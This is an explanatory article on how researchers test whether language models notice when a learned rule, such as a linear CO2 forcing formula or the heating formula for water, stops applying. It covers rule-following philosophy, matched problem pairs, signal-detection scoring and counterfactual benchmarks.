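# Testing whether language models recognize the limits of a learned rule

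## What it means for a rule to have limits

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. In the process it learns rules, which here means regularities that it applies to cases that were not in its training data. A rule can be a physics formula, a method of solving equations, a convention of a board game, a scheme for sorting things into categories or a pattern of grammar.

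Few rules hold everywhere. Adding an *s* gives the correct plural of *book* but not of *sheep*. Newton's mechanics predicts the motion of trains very well but that of particles near the speed of light badly. The conditions under which a rule gives the right answer are its *range of validity* (physicists often speak of a "regime"), and its *limit* is the point or condition at which that range ends. Applying a rule beyond its limit is *overextension*. The error is easy to miss because the result usually looks sensible. *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a calculation can give a result with a plausible size and the right units, and even run without error as code, while using a formula that does not apply.

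### An example: the heating from carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air keeps some heat from escaping to space. Climate scientists express the effect of a change in its concentration as radiative forcing, the extra heat that the change adds to the climate system, in watts per square metre (W/m²). A simple formula for it appears in the 2001 report of the IPCC's *Working Group I*, the physical-science arm of the United Nations body that reviews climate research. With a starting concentration of 280 parts per million (ppm), roughly the level before industrialization, it reads:

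forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / 280)

C is the new concentration in ppm and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant comes from Myhre and colleagues, who fitted it in 1998 to detailed calculations of how radiation passes through the atmosphere. Someone who knows only how steeply the forcing rises at 280 ppm might use a linear rule instead. The slope of the logarithmic curve at that point is 5.35/280, or about 0.019 W/m² for each added ppm, which gives:

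forcing = (5.35 / 280) × (C − 280)

For a rise of 5% the two rules nearly agree. For a doubling they do not.

| CO2 concentration | Linear rule (W/m²) | Logarithmic rule (W/m²) | Linear rule too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 294 ppm (5% rise) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.5% |
| 350 ppm (25% rise) | 1.34 | 1.19 | 12% |
| 560 ppm (doubling) | 5.35 | 3.71 | 44% |

The algebra shows why the linear rule fails for large rises. If x is the fractional rise, so that C = 280(1 + x), the linear rule gives 5.35x and the logarithmic rule gives 5.35 ln(1 + x). For small x, ln(1 + x) is x − x²/2 plus smaller terms, so the linear rule overshoots by a fraction of about x/2. As x grows, the neglected terms become too large to ignore. Physically, each added ppm contributes less than the one before, while each doubling adds a roughly constant amount, about 4 W/m² according to Romps in *Why we get the same forcing for each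 doubling of CO2*.

The linear rule has no sharp cutoff, so its limit depends on how much error one tolerates. Ran and colleagues, who use this formula among others to test language models, accept a pair of test problems only if the two rules agree within 2% on one problem and differ by at least 15% on the other. With a start at 280 ppm, those thresholds fall at about 291 and 368 ppm, and a problem set between them would be neither clearly inside the linear rule's range nor clearly outside it. The real atmosphere is already above both thresholds. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026) reports a mean of 425.6 ppm for 2025, where the linear rule is about 24% too high.

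The logarithmic rule also has a limit. Etminan, Myhre and colleagues found in *Radiative forcing of carbon dioxide, methane, and nitrous oxide* (2016) that at 2000 ppm, far above the concentrations used for the 1998 fit, the forcing is about 10% higher than the rule gives. NOAA now uses a longer expression in which the multiplier changes with the concentrations of CO2 and nitrous oxide. A replacement rule is therefore usually another rule with a wider range, and a case described as "outside" is always outside the range of some particular rule.

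### Four abilities behind one answer

Suppose a model is asked for the forcing from a doubling of CO2 from 280 ppm, and it answers 5.35 W/m². This is the *old-rule answer*, the wrong value that the familiar rule gives to a problem beyond its limit. It equals the constant in the formula only because the rise happens to equal the starting concentration. The model may not have recognized that a doubling is too large a change for the linear rule. It may have recognized this but had no other formula to use. Or it may have correctly written that the linear rule breaks down for large changes and then used it anyway. A model that avoids all three errors can still get the arithmetic wrong, for example by using a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one, which gives 1.61 W/m².

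A wrong answer can result from a failure in any of four abilities: noticing that the rule has failed, knowing the replacement, carrying it out, and acting on what one has noticed. Researchers look for noticing in the model's behaviour, without making any claim about its inner life. They do this most directly through a *validity judgement*, the model's explicit statement on whether the rule applies to the case at hand. They can also separate the abilities by giving the model one missing piece of information at a time. If the model answers correctly once the question states the correct formula, it was able to carry the formula out. If it needs only a warning that the usual formula fails, it knew the replacement but had not noticed that it was needed.

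A model can also answer correctly without noticing that a rule has limits. For example, a model that uses the logarithmic rule for every CO2 problem gets both the 5% rise and the doubling right. Ran and colleagues concede that, for the models they trained, success on both kinds of problem does not show whether a model chooses between formulas or has adopted the more general one.

More than one response is acceptable beyond a rule's limit. The best response to the doubling is to switch to the logarithmic rule and answer 3.71. A model that lacks that rule can abstain, either by declining to give a definite answer or by saying what is missing. It can also give an estimate, with less confidence than it would have for a small rise. If it knows that each added ppm contributes less than the last, it can say that the true value is below 5.35. Abstaining is the right response when no one could answer,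 but it deserves less credit when the replacement rule is in standard textbooks.

A model can also be too cautious. *Over-restriction* is refusing or abandoning a rule where it still holds. A model that declared every formula invalid would never overextend one, but it would be useless. When Ran and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, running without extended reasoning, whether the standard formula held, it answered no for 32% of the problems beyond the limit and 6% of those within it. The 32% is meaningful only in comparison with the 6%. Researchers therefore build matched pairs of an *inside problem*, within the rule's range of validity, and an *outside problem*, beyond it, that are otherwise as alike as possible.

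### When the rule still holds and the model fails

Accuracy can also collapse where the rule has no limit. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but a person using it to add two 35-digit numbers by hand may well make a mistake because their own competence is limited.

Language models show the same pattern. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave several models an explicit addition procedure: add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, drop the digits just used, and repeat until none remain. On 100 problems at each length, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% at 5 digits to 39% at 35, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to zero. The researchers also asked for every intermediate step. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps, so a correct sum was poor evidence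 that the model had followed the procedure. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence of where the strongest systems of late 2026 would fail.

A rule used past the limit of its validity needs replacing, but a model past the limit of its competence should keep the rule and either get help carrying it out or lower its confidence. A calculator would fix the errors in the long addition, but for the doubling of CO2 it would only produce the wrong answer, 5.35, more reliably. The two limits can look identical on a graph of accuracy against difficulty, but the wrong answers can help distinguish them. Overextension tends to produce the old rule's answer repeatedly. In a long addition, the familiar rule gives the correct answer, so the errors have no such value to cluster around.

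### Where a model's rules come from

A language model learns most of its rules in *pretraining*, the initial training on a vast body of text. It learns others in *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of material. A rule can also come from the *prompt*, the text a user gives the model, which may state the rule or imply it through a few examples. Ran and colleagues use all three sources in their experiments. Their models learn some physical formulas in pretraining and others from worked examples in fine-tuning, and some versions of a problem include the formula in the question.

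How a model learns a rule affects what determines the rule's limit. Physics determines where a textbook formula fails, whether or not the model has read about the failure. An experimenter who invents a rule also decides where it stops applying. But if the model sees only a handful of examples, the rule's limit may be undetermined.

### The rule-following problem

Philosophers know this difficulty from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). *Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg, 2020) discusses its best-known case, a pupil who has learned to continue number series on command. Told "+2", he correctly writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that such a person might naturally take the order to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up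 to 3000. Every number the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both this reading and the teacher's.

Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic proposes that by "plus" this person always meant *quus*, a function that equals the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise, so the answer should be 5. The proposal is absurd, yet it agrees with every sum the person had done before. In effect, the sceptic claims that addition as this person learned it has a limit at 57 that nobody had run into.

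The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the facts about a person that might refute the sceptic. A general instruction held in the mind fails, because the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction too. The most debated candidate is the person's disposition to give certain answers, which faces two objections that matter for language models. First, dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too large for anyone to add. Second, they include mistakes. If Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, an account based purely on dispositions implies that Smith makes no error and correctly follows a different function. Similarly, if a model drops carries in long sums, its answers alone cannot show whether it is making mistakes in addition or correctly computing a different function.

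Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that people count as adding when their answers agree well enough with those of the rest of their community. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) likewise stresses custom, training and public criteria of use. Others reject how the puzzle is framed. According to Ginsborg, John McDowell holds that people who take part in a practice such as counting by twos can simply know which rule is in force. Ginsborg thinks the pupil makes a more basic mistake, which is that what he does fails to fit what he did before, and that this kind of fit comes before any grasp of a rule.

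Researchers who test models need not settle that dispute. They need only accept its starting point, that a finite set of examples fits many rules and many limits. For example, measurements of forcing at carbon dioxide concentrations between 280 and 291 ppm cannot separate the linear rule from the logarithmic one at a tolerance of 2%, but radiative transfer calculations can. In grammar and games, the practice of speakers and players determines a rule's limits. The experimenter must set the limit of a rule taught in the prompt, either by stating it or by showing cases on both sides of it. Otherwise, a model that continues the examples in an unexpected way has not demonstrably made a mistake.

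### A criticism of benchmarks

Barman and colleagues use the puzzle to criticize the usual way of evaluating models. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Researchers typically keep these problems out of the training data and treat success on them as a sign that the model has learned the underlying rule. But Barman and colleagues argue that a held-out set is just another finite collection of uses. If it contains only small numbers, a model can pass whether it has learned plus or quus. Test sets labeled "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data, may not help much either, because some are quite close to that data.

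Their own training experiments show how misleading a good score can be. They trained SmolLM-135M, a very small model, on sums of numbers with up to six digits. It scored 95% on new sums of those lengths, 16% when the numbers had one or two more digits, and zero when they had three or four more. A larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on up to 20 digits, also scored zero at three or four extra digits, but reached 34% when the researchers added a scheme that marks which digits belong in the same column. The scheme contains no instructions for adding or carrying. They think it narrows the ways the finite examples can be extended, which the examples alone had left open.

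They consider several replies to the sceptic. One is that a trained model has a disposition to add, but the sceptic asks what makes it a disposition to add and not to "quadd". Another is that the transformer, the design behind current language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but that does not show that a given model has learned addition. They say Kripke's appeal to the community helps less with models than with people, because a speaker remains open to correction by others, while a model under test is checked against a fixed record of past judgements.

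Barman and colleagues propose more direct tests of two capacities, recursion (as in the long additions) and abstraction. They test abstraction with 214 pairs of school word problems. The model writes a general formula for the first problem, such as (a − b − c) × d for eggs produced, eaten, used in baking and sold, and then applies its own formula to a second problem with a different story and different numbers. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they could solve the second problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use the formula.

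These tests find differences that an ordinary score hides, but they do not answer the argument that motivates them. Sums of up to 35 digits are also a finite set, and some quus-like function agrees with addition on all of them. Accepted in full, the argument would count against any test of anyone, including humans. Its practical use is in choosing problems. One sum of numbers above 57 is enough to separate plus from quus, which agree on every sum of numbers below 57. Similarly, a question about a 5% rise in CO2 barely distinguishes a model that uses the linear rule from one that uses the logarithm, but their answers differ by 1.64 W/m² when the question is about a doubling.

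## Building and scoring problems on both sides of a limit

A kitchen example shows how to build a matched pair of inside and outside problems. A school formula gives the rise in temperature of heated water:

rise in °C = heat / (4.2 × mass)

Heat is in kilojoules (kJ) and mass in kilograms. The formula works until the water boils. In an open pot at sea level, the water then stays at about 100 °C, and further heat turns some of it into steam.

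### Constructing a matched pair

The researcher first chooses a rule with a documented limit, because a researcher who misremembers the limit will mark correct answers as wrong. For each formula in Ran and colleagues' physics benchmark, one team member checked the formula, its limit and its replacement against the original source, and another independently repeated the check.

The next step is to write an inside problem: "An open pot at sea level holds 1 kg of water at 20 °C. A stove adds 168 kJ of heat to the water. What is its final temperature?" The formula gives a rise of 40 degrees, so the answer is 60 °C. Changing 20 °C to 80 °C produces the outside problem. The formula now gives 120 °C, the old-rule answer, but the correct answer is 100 °C. The two problems have the same length and differ in one number.

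The outside text must not mention the boiling point, because that would hint at the replacement rule. Both texts must also include all the information needed to apply the replacement rule. If "open pot at sea level" appeared only in the outside problem, a model could react to the extra detail without recognizing why it matters.

Someone must then verify both answers, preferably by deriving each one twice. Where possible, a written rule should determine what counts as correct. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, test whether models can tell when a tool would improve a situation. They use language models to describe what each tool does, but a fixed formula computes every correct answer from those descriptions.

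Finally, the two rules must give nearly the same answer inside the limit and clearly different answers outside it, relative to the error the scoring allows. Ran and colleagues accept any answer within 5% of the correct value, and their thresholds for the difference between the rules are 2% inside the limit and 15% outside it. Either rule therefore earns credit on an inside problem, while the old rule's answer is marked wrong on an outside one.

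One pair is not enough, so researchers generate many with different numbers. No single number should predict the answer. If every outside problem started at 80 °C, a model could learn to answer "100" whenever it saw a high starting temperature. Some inside problems should therefore start at 80 °C with less heat (42 kJ brings the water to 90 °C), and some outside problems should start at 20 °C with more heat. Dong and colleagues build this balance into sets of four questions. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse, so neither the tool nor the room predicts the answer alone. They also trained a simple classifier on the wording of their questions, and it did no better than chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools, which suggests that the wording did not reveal the answers.

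### Control versions

A low score on outside problems can have several causes. Further versions of the same problem help to separate them.

| Version | Example | Correct answer | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface variant | The water starts at 50 °C | 90 °C | Sensitivity to any change in a problem |
| Supplied rule | Outside problem plus "Boiling water in an open pot at sea level stays at 100 °C" | 100 °C | Ability to carry out the new rule |
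| Warning only | Outside problem plus "The usual heating formula does not hold here" | 100 °C | Whether noticing was the missing step |
| Comprehension check | "How hot is the water before the stove adds heat?" | 80 °C | Understanding of the changed condition |

A *surface variant* changes the problem but keeps the familiar method valid. If accuracy falls as much on surface variants as on problems outside the limit, the limit is probably not the cause. The model may have memorized the original problem or may be unreliable whenever the numbers change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same contrast with competition mathematics.

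The sentence that supplies the rule also reveals that the usual formula is not enough, so a correct answer to this version does not show that the model would have noticed the limit on its own. Researchers can also add the warning to problems inside the limit, where it is false. A model that then abandons the formula is over-restricting it.

Comprehension checks are most useful when the problem states an unfamiliar condition. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed them in *Reasoning or Reciting?* for counterfactual variants, in which a new assumption replaces the default one. When they tested addition in base 9, for example, they also asked which number follows a given one. In base 9, 20 follows 18, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10. The check has to be much easier than the main task and have different answers under the two assumptions. Passing it shows only a surface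 understanding of the new condition.

### Measures of accuracy

Let A stand for the percentage of correct answers on each version. The main measures are:

accuracy gap = A(inside) − A(outside)

difference of differences = [A(inside) − A(outside)] − [A(inside) − A(surface)]

old-rule share = outside errors that equal the old-rule answer / all outside errors

The difference of differences is the accuracy lost at the limit minus the accuracy lost to a harmless change. If both variants come from the same inside problems, A(inside) cancels, leaving A(surface) − A(outside). Otherwise, the full expression is necessary.

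Suppose a model attempts 100 pairs, along with their surface and supplied-rule versions. These invented results show what each measure can establish:

| Result | Count | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inside problems correct | 90 of 100 | |
| Outside problems correct | 50 of 100 | Accuracy gap: 40 points |
| Surface variants correct | 86 of 100 | Difference of differences: 36 points |
| Outside errors equal to the old-rule answer | 35 of 50 | Old-rule share: 70% |
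| Correct once the problem supplies the new rule | 85 of 100 | Recovery: 35 points |

The 40-point gap shows that the model does worse beyond the limit, but not why. A harmless change of numbers lowers the score by only 4 points, so the other 36 are related to crossing the limit. The model could still be losing those points because the problems beyond the limit are harder.

The old-rule share is more direct evidence of overextension. When the answer can be any number, a model is very unlikely to match the old-rule answer 35 times by accident. But in a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guessed at random among the three wrong ones would choose the old-rule answer a third of the time. The share does not show whether the model noticed the limit.

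The score also depends on the denominator. *LastingBench* (2025) uses a related measure of memorization, the share of all contradictory questions to which a model still gives the original answer. It was as high as 40%, for Claude 3 Haiku on one set of questions. By that method the invented model scores 35%, not 70%. A share of errors can also rise as a model improves. If training removed the 15 other errors and changed nothing else, outside accuracy would rise to 65%, while the old-rule share of errors would rise from 70% to 100%.

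When the new rule is supplied, accuracy is only 5 points lower than on problems inside the limit, so difficulty in carrying out the rule explains little of the gap. In the warning-only version, accuracy of 80% would suggest that the model had failed to notice it needed the new rule, while accuracy near 50% would mean that it either did not know the rule or could not retrieve it.

Supplying the rule added 35 correct answers, but this total does not prove that it corrected the 35 old-rule errors. The model must have corrected at least 35 of the 50 problems it originally got wrong, but as few as 20 of those could be old-rule errors, because the other 15 corrections could be to problems it got wrong in other ways. Researchers have to compare the answers problem by problem to find how many old-rule errors the model corrected.

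### Validity judgements and blanket suspicion

Validity judgements need their own measures. If a test contains only problems outside the rule's limit, a model that always says the rule fails gets a perfect score. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models accept false claims about a photograph's location, rejects raw accuracy for this reason. Adding a few problems inside the limit is not enough, because a model that always says the rule fails would still score 90% on a test with 90 outside problems and 10 inside ones.

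The remedy is to score the two sides separately. The *hit rate* H is the share of outside problems where the model answers that the rule fails. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of inside problems where it gives the same answer. A model that always answers that the rule fails has H = F = 100%, so H − F is zero.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) pairs requests for recommendations that rest on a flawed premise, such as a preference that the user's history contradicts, with sound versions of the same requests. Eleven models detected 51.5% of the flawed requests on average. A model that objected to every request would have detected all the flawed ones, and only the sound versions would show that it objects to valid requests too.

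H − F mixes a model's ability to tell the two sides apart with its readiness to object. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The *sensitivity* d′ measures how well the model distinguishes outside from inside problems. The *criterion* c is positive if the model is reluctant to object and negative if it objects readily.

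Suppose one model objects to 60% of outside problems and 10% of inside ones, and another objects to 90% and 40%. Both judge 75% of a balanced test correctly, and both have an H − F of 50 points and a d′ of 1.53. But c is 0.51 for the first model, which misses many limits, and −0.51 for the second, which often rejects valid rules. A third model with the same d′ could object to only 21% of outside problems and 1% of inside ones. Its H − F would be 20 points because it rarely objects. For DeepSeek V4 Flash in Ran and colleagues' experiment, the rates of 32% and 6% give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 1.0, which indicates some ability to distinguish outside problems from inside ones and a strong tendency not to object.

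Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast in real models. On a benchmark about when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

Two problems can distort d′. If a model never raises a false alarm, z(F) is minus infinity. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which applies d′ to judgements of building damage, handles this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally on both sides of the limit. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal variation and another measure, based on confidence ratings, that assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions.

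### Outside problems may simply be harder

Replacement rules are often more complicated than the rules they replace. Wu and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of their tasks but concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, addition in base 11 involves an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. In MATH-Perturb, the changes that break the original method are designed to require harder skills, so a lower score is not by itself evidence that a model missed the change.

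A task can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the limit. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that more demanding test formats lowered scores on four kinds of task, especially for smaller models.

It can be hard to tell whether a model fails a puzzle because the material is unfamiliar or because the puzzle requires some other skill. Critics gave GPT-4 letter analogies in a shuffled alphabet and took its poor results as evidence that it depended on familiar material. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the puzzles also require counting positions in a list, which language models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find those positions, it did about as well as people.

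This weakens the critics' conclusion but does not prove that counting was the whole problem, because the version without code had to answer with no explanation, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. A cleaner experiment would have allowed the same reasoning in both conditions and changed only the access to code.

The supplied-rule version is the most general remedy because it measures how hard the replacement rule is to apply. Researchers can also provide a calculator or code on both sides of the limit, or look for limits where the problem gets no harder on the other side. In the boiling pot problem, for example, the answer outside the limit takes no more arithmetic than the answer inside it. The old-rule share helps too, since difficulty alone would tend to scatter the wrong answers rather than concentrate them on the old rule's answer.

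### Leakage into training data

Once researchers publish a test, its problems can enter the training data of later models and raise their scores. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on the test problems themselves raised its score from 83.2% to 99.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 52.4% to 97.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On a benchmark that generates new problems for each test, training on one batch raised the score on another from 36.1% to only 57.4%.

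Leakage can distort an accuracy gap in either direction. If only the familiar original has leaked, the model can recall its answer, which inflates inside accuracy and widens the gap. If the outside problem has also leaked, the model can recall both answers, and the gap shrinks. Researchers should generate new numbers for both sides. They also need some rules that no earlier test has used, because new numbers do not help if a model has learned that problems about heating a pot of water tend to end at 100 °C.

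Checking for leakage afterwards is less reliable. One common method is to give a model the beginning of a problem and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tried this on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest held after all seven tested models were trained. When the models saw the first 80% of a problem, they reproduced the rest exactly in 6.2% of cases, because contest problems often end in a predictable phrase. When they saw only the first 40% or 60%, they produced no exact matches.

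The method can also miss leakage. Two of the models derive from base models that earlier researchers suspected were heavily contaminated, yet they showed almost no specific recall of the test. Anand therefore treats a lack of recall as weak evidence that the test did not leak, and recommends comparing results with those on similar problems written after the models were trained.

### Variation between runs and between rules

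Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same problem correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of the same 95-task test with an unchanged configuration. Some of that variation came from the scoring, because a language model rewrote the criteria and judged the answers anew in each run. Checking answers against computed values with a fixed tolerance removes this part of the variation, and running each problem several times reduces the rest.

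Running the same problems more times cannot replace adding new problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examines coding tests in which researchers pool all the runs as if they were independent. For conclusions about new problems, the correct margin of error was about twice as wide as the pooled one, and 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Researchers can correct the margin by resampling the problems first, then the runs within each problem, and recalculating the score each time.

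Problems that test the same rule are not independent either. A model that does not know about boiling will fail every version of the pot problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies a standard correction to the differences between paired scores:

variance multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of problems in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If the 100 invented pairs tested 100 unrelated rules, the 95% margin of error on the 40-point gap would be roughly 11 points. If they tested ten rules with ten pairs each, and r were 0.5, the variance would be 5.5 times as large and the margin about 27 points. Even 27 points may be too small, since *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual methods underestimate uncertainty when there are few groups. For a given number of problems, a test is therefore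 more informative when it covers more rules with fewer pairs for each.

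## Tasks whose stated rules depart from the familiar ones

In some counterfactual tasks, the researcher tells the model which new rule replaces the familiar one. The model then does not have to detect the change or recall the replacement, and only has to apply the new rule without reverting to the familiar one.

### Arithmetic in base 9 and other altered tasks

Wu and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2023. They treat a task as a function of two inputs, the problem and the "world", meaning the conditions that determine the problem's answer. For addition, the problem is a pair of numbers and the world includes the number base. A new base changes the answers, but the procedure is still to add column by column and carry. A model that has learned the general procedure should therefore do about equally well in both bases, provided they are equally hard.

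In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. The sum 45 + 36 is therefore 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over, and 4 + 3 + 1 makes eight. In base 10, the answer would be 81. In the chess task, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the model judges whether a four-move opening is legal. White can normally begin by moving a knight to f3, but no knight can reach f3 in one move from the new starting squares.

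The 11 tasks also cover programming, grammar, drawing and music. These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models in the study, when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

| Task | Altered rule | Familiar version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
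| Legality of a chess opening | Knights and bishops swap squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Two cards must share a number and the third must differ | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The comprehension checks show that GPT-4 had usually registered the new condition. In chess, it always gave the right starting squares for the swapped pieces, but it did no better than guessing when judging whether openings were legal. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

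Performance drops much less in logical deduction, possibly because the task allows a shortcut. Wu and colleagues made the premises false by replacing words, for example turning statements about dogs into statements about headphones. A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and solve the familiar problem, but no such substitution works for addition in base 9.

GPT-4 added more accurately in bases that are common in ordinary text than in bases closer to base 10. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. In another task, the model worked out coordinates from compass directions. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 71% when the task swapped north and south, and to 9% when it rotated the whole map by 180 degrees. Wu and colleagues suggest that the swap was easier because the vertical axis points down in some graphics software.

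They also found that accuracy on the familiar and altered versions tended to rise and fall together. In SET, GPT-4 scored 100% on the familiar version and 61% on the altered one when it had to find one missing card, 24% and 6% when it had to find two, and 15% and 3% when it had to find all three. Models that did better on a familiar task usually did better on its variant as well. Wu and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and part of it is expected because finding three cards is harder than finding one under any rule. One exception was Google's PaLM-2, which scored 91% on the map turned by 180 degrees and 84% on the normal map, while GPT-4's score fell sharply on the turned map.

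Wu and colleagues conclude that some skill transfers, based on these correlations and the better-than-chance scores on most variants. They write that reasoning and reciting, the two possibilities named in their paper's title, "can co-exist in a continuum". They tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so its scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

### Logic puzzles with unusual rules

A changed rule often makes a problem harder as well as less familiar. In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the two effects separately. They compared 1,389 standard puzzles from ten games, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, with 5,250 altered ones. Some alterations enlarge the search for a solution or complicate the clues. Others change a puzzle's form, for instance by replacing digits with letters, or its rules, for instance by requiring each diagonal of a Sudoku to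 contain every digit once. A further group of puzzles has no solution.

All 21 models they tested did worse on the altered puzzles. In their presentation at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Liang and colleagues put the average fall at about 64% to 35%. Most of the models date from 2025, and nearly all wrote extended reasoning before answering. Because many puzzles combine several alterations, the researchers used a regression to estimate how many points each kind cost the openly available models:

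| Alteration | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| Larger search | 39.1 | 25.5 |
| Unusual form | 23.1 | 0.1 |
| Changed rule | 14.0 | 29.6 |

Size was the main source of difficulty across the ten games. In Binario, a puzzle about filling a grid with two symbols, scores fell by 74 points as size increased. Part of this drop may reflect the test's limit on reasoning, which counted a run as wrong if an openly available model had not finished reasoning within 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words).

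The Minesweeper result is the study's best evidence that unfamiliar rules lower accuracy. Normally, a cell shows the number of mines around it. Under the new rule it shows the number of clusters of mines, so a cell with three mines around it, two of them joined, shows 2 instead of 3. The new puzzles include more clues and have a smaller search space than the originals, but accuracy still fell by 29.6 points. Some steps are harder despite the smaller search, however, because a model now has to keep track of which mines are connected, as Liang and colleagues note.

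An analysis of the errors suggests the same conclusion. The team sampled 50 wrong answers from each of four models and had three other language models sort them by cause, with humans settling the cases where all three disagreed. For gpt-oss-120b, the strongest of the openly available models, 18% of the errors came from misunderstanding the puzzle or applying an unsuitable method, 38% from false statements during the reasoning, and 28% from exhaustive searches that grew too complex. The sample covers all the alterations, so it cannot isolate the errors that a changed rule caused. But it suggests that applying the familiar rule caused a minority of the errors, at least for the stronger models.

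A correct answer could also be misleading. When MiniMax-M1, the weakest model, labelled an impossible puzzle "unsolvable", it often did so because it had failed to find a solution, without identifying any contradiction.

### Physics in invented worlds

More recent models still revert to familiar rules when they have to reason at length in an unfamiliar system. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) evaluates Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three such systems. In the first, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration, so a steady push produces a steady speed and an object stops the moment the push ends. The second is Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and each substance moves toward its natural place. In the third, called Decay World, every directly measurable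 quantity of a closed system shrinks by 1% per second.

In Zhang, the model has to infer the rules from 10 to 12 everyday observations, so it must both set aside ordinary physics and learn rules from examples. The task has four stages, in which the model infers the rules, rewrites them in a usable form, predicts the outcomes of new situations, and checks its own work for errors. Each stage is a new session that receives only the text of earlier answers. Zhang also bans words such as "acceleration" and "energy" because they could bring in familiar physics.

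Each model made five attempts in each world. An attempt passed only if the rules, their rewritten form and every prediction were acceptable. In the first two worlds, the set of rules also had to be concise and well organized.

| World | Attempts passed | Predictions with the right direction but wrong ratio | Flawed attempts in which the model's review found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 6 of 15 | 0 of 45 | 5 of 6 |
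| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 | (mostly non-numerical) | 7 of 9 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 | 23 of 60 | 10 of 15 |

The wrong ratios in Decay World are direct evidence of overextension. No model predicted that a quantity would change in the wrong direction, but 23 of the 60 numerical predictions had a ratio that follows from ordinary physics, most often because the model had assumed that energy was the quantity that decays. For example, if a pendulum starts with a small swing of 10 cm and the swing itself shrinks by 1% per second, it is about 3.7 cm wide after 100 seconds. But the energy of a small swing is proportional to the square of its width, so if the energy shrinks by 1% per second, the swing shrinks by only about 0.5% per second and is still about 6 cm wide. The swing shrinks in both cases, so the mistake can be detected only from the numerical prediction.

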